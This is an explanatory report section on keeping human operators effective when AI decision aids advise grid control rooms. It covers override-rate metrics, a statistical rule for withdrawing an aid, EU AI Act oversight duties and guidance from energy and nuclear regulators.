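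The override rate is the share of a source's recommendations that operators reject. Managers may take a falling rate as a sign of success, but it can also mean that operators have stopped checking. The invented figures below show two ways the rate could fall by the same amount between January and June.

| Measure | January | June, better aid | June, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
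| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that operators reject | 70 | 28 | 40 |
| Correct ones that operators reject | 45 | 48 | 36 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 | 12 | 60 |

The two cases differ in the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject. To estimate that share, a reviewer has to find out which accepted recommendations were wrong. In a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations from January, the reviewer would expect to find about 7 wrong ones. In a sample of the same size from June, the number would be about 3 if the aid has improved and about 13 if operators are checking less.

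Comparing sources is quicker but less certain. If the override rate falls for only one aid, that aid may have changed, but workload or habits are a more likely cause if it falls for all of them at once. The log can also show how often operators open the raw readings before they accept advice. A drop in how often they do so is a warning. Little reassurance can be drawn from a steady rate, because the students who worked with the robot looked at nearly everything and still missed more defects.

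Operators should receive their individual results, since expecting such feedback reduced loafing in the experiments. If managers use the same figures for discipline, operators may start opening readings just to have it logged.

### A rule for withdrawing an aid

Before an aid enters service, while nobody depends on it, the site should decide what would justify withdrawing it. Suppose the grid aids miss 5% of overloads and the site suspends them if they miss 10 or more in a batch of 100. Aids still missing 5% would reach that limit in about 3% of batches. If the miss rate doubled to 10%, they would reach it in 55%. At a desk with 100 overloads every three and a half days, the site would detect the doubling within about a week on average. It would also suspend aids that had not worsened about once every four months, which may be acceptable if restoring them takes an hour but excessive if it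 takes a week.

Some events, such as an unannounced update or an input known to be wrong, call for suspension without any counting. Any operator should be able to suspend an aid at once, and a named manager should approve its return after engineers have found the cause. A suspended aid must clearly show that it is off, or operators may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as they did at FirstEnergy. If software combines several aids into one verdict, engineers must also remove the suspended aid's contribution.

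### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk if they are used as safety components in managing and operating road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI safety components in certain regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, to take effect three days later.

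The Act uses "operator" for companies, including suppliers and importers, and not for the person at the desk. The company that runs the control room is the "deployer", and the one that develops the aid is usually the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains these definitions and the new wording on safety components. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the amendment's introductory text, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or performance optimisation do not qualify.

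An overload alarm sold to protect staff and equipment would therefore probably be high-risk, while a tool that suggests cheaper ways to route power probably would not. Operators may depend on both in the same way. A site should get each aid's intended purpose in writing and take legal advice on borderline cases, but it can apply the same internal review to every aid, whatever its legal class.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because participants in a study by Gegoff and colleagues accepted about a third of the better aid's wrong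 recommendations despite being told that even this aid was imperfect. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch, so the site must choose one and test it.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If an aid faces one serious fault a month, six months of logs will cover only six such faults, so deployers will usually want to keep the logs for years.

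The amendment relaxed the general duty on staff training. The original text required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but they must now take measures to support it. The site still chooses which failures to practise and how often.

The legal triggers for action also leave gaps. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Overloads that an aid misses and an operator catches in time would not count, although they are the best early evidence of drift. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A planned update could therefore alter an aid's threshold without meeting this definition.

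Older aids may remain exempt from the high-risk requirements for longer. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without additional requirements until it significantly changes the design. Changed conditions at the site do not count as a design change, even if they make the aid much less reliable. The European Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. Providers cannot easily know which other aids at a desk use the same data as theirs, so the site still has to examine the aids together.

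The EU is bringing the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation through that sector's own legislation, so air traffic centres have to consult that legislation rather than the Act.

### Guidance and sector regulators

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, which is not legally binding, advises owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with a safe way to continue if the AI fails. It supports introducing an aid in stages and having a tested fallback, but each site has to decide how many misses it will tolerate and when to withdraw an aid.

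Electricity rules mostly concern results, whatever tools operators use. In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails, a failure that went unnoticed at FirstEnergy. An AI aid that stops without warning poses the same danger, so it makes sense for a site to give it a similar monitor. In May 2025, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI that describes good practice under existing rules.

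The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint considerations on AI in September 2024. Under these, the scrutiny a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on how much it does without human involvement. An aid that only advises may therefore face less scrutiny than one that acts. Lighter scrutiny is reasonable only if operators actually check the advice, and the plant's log has to provide evidence that they do.
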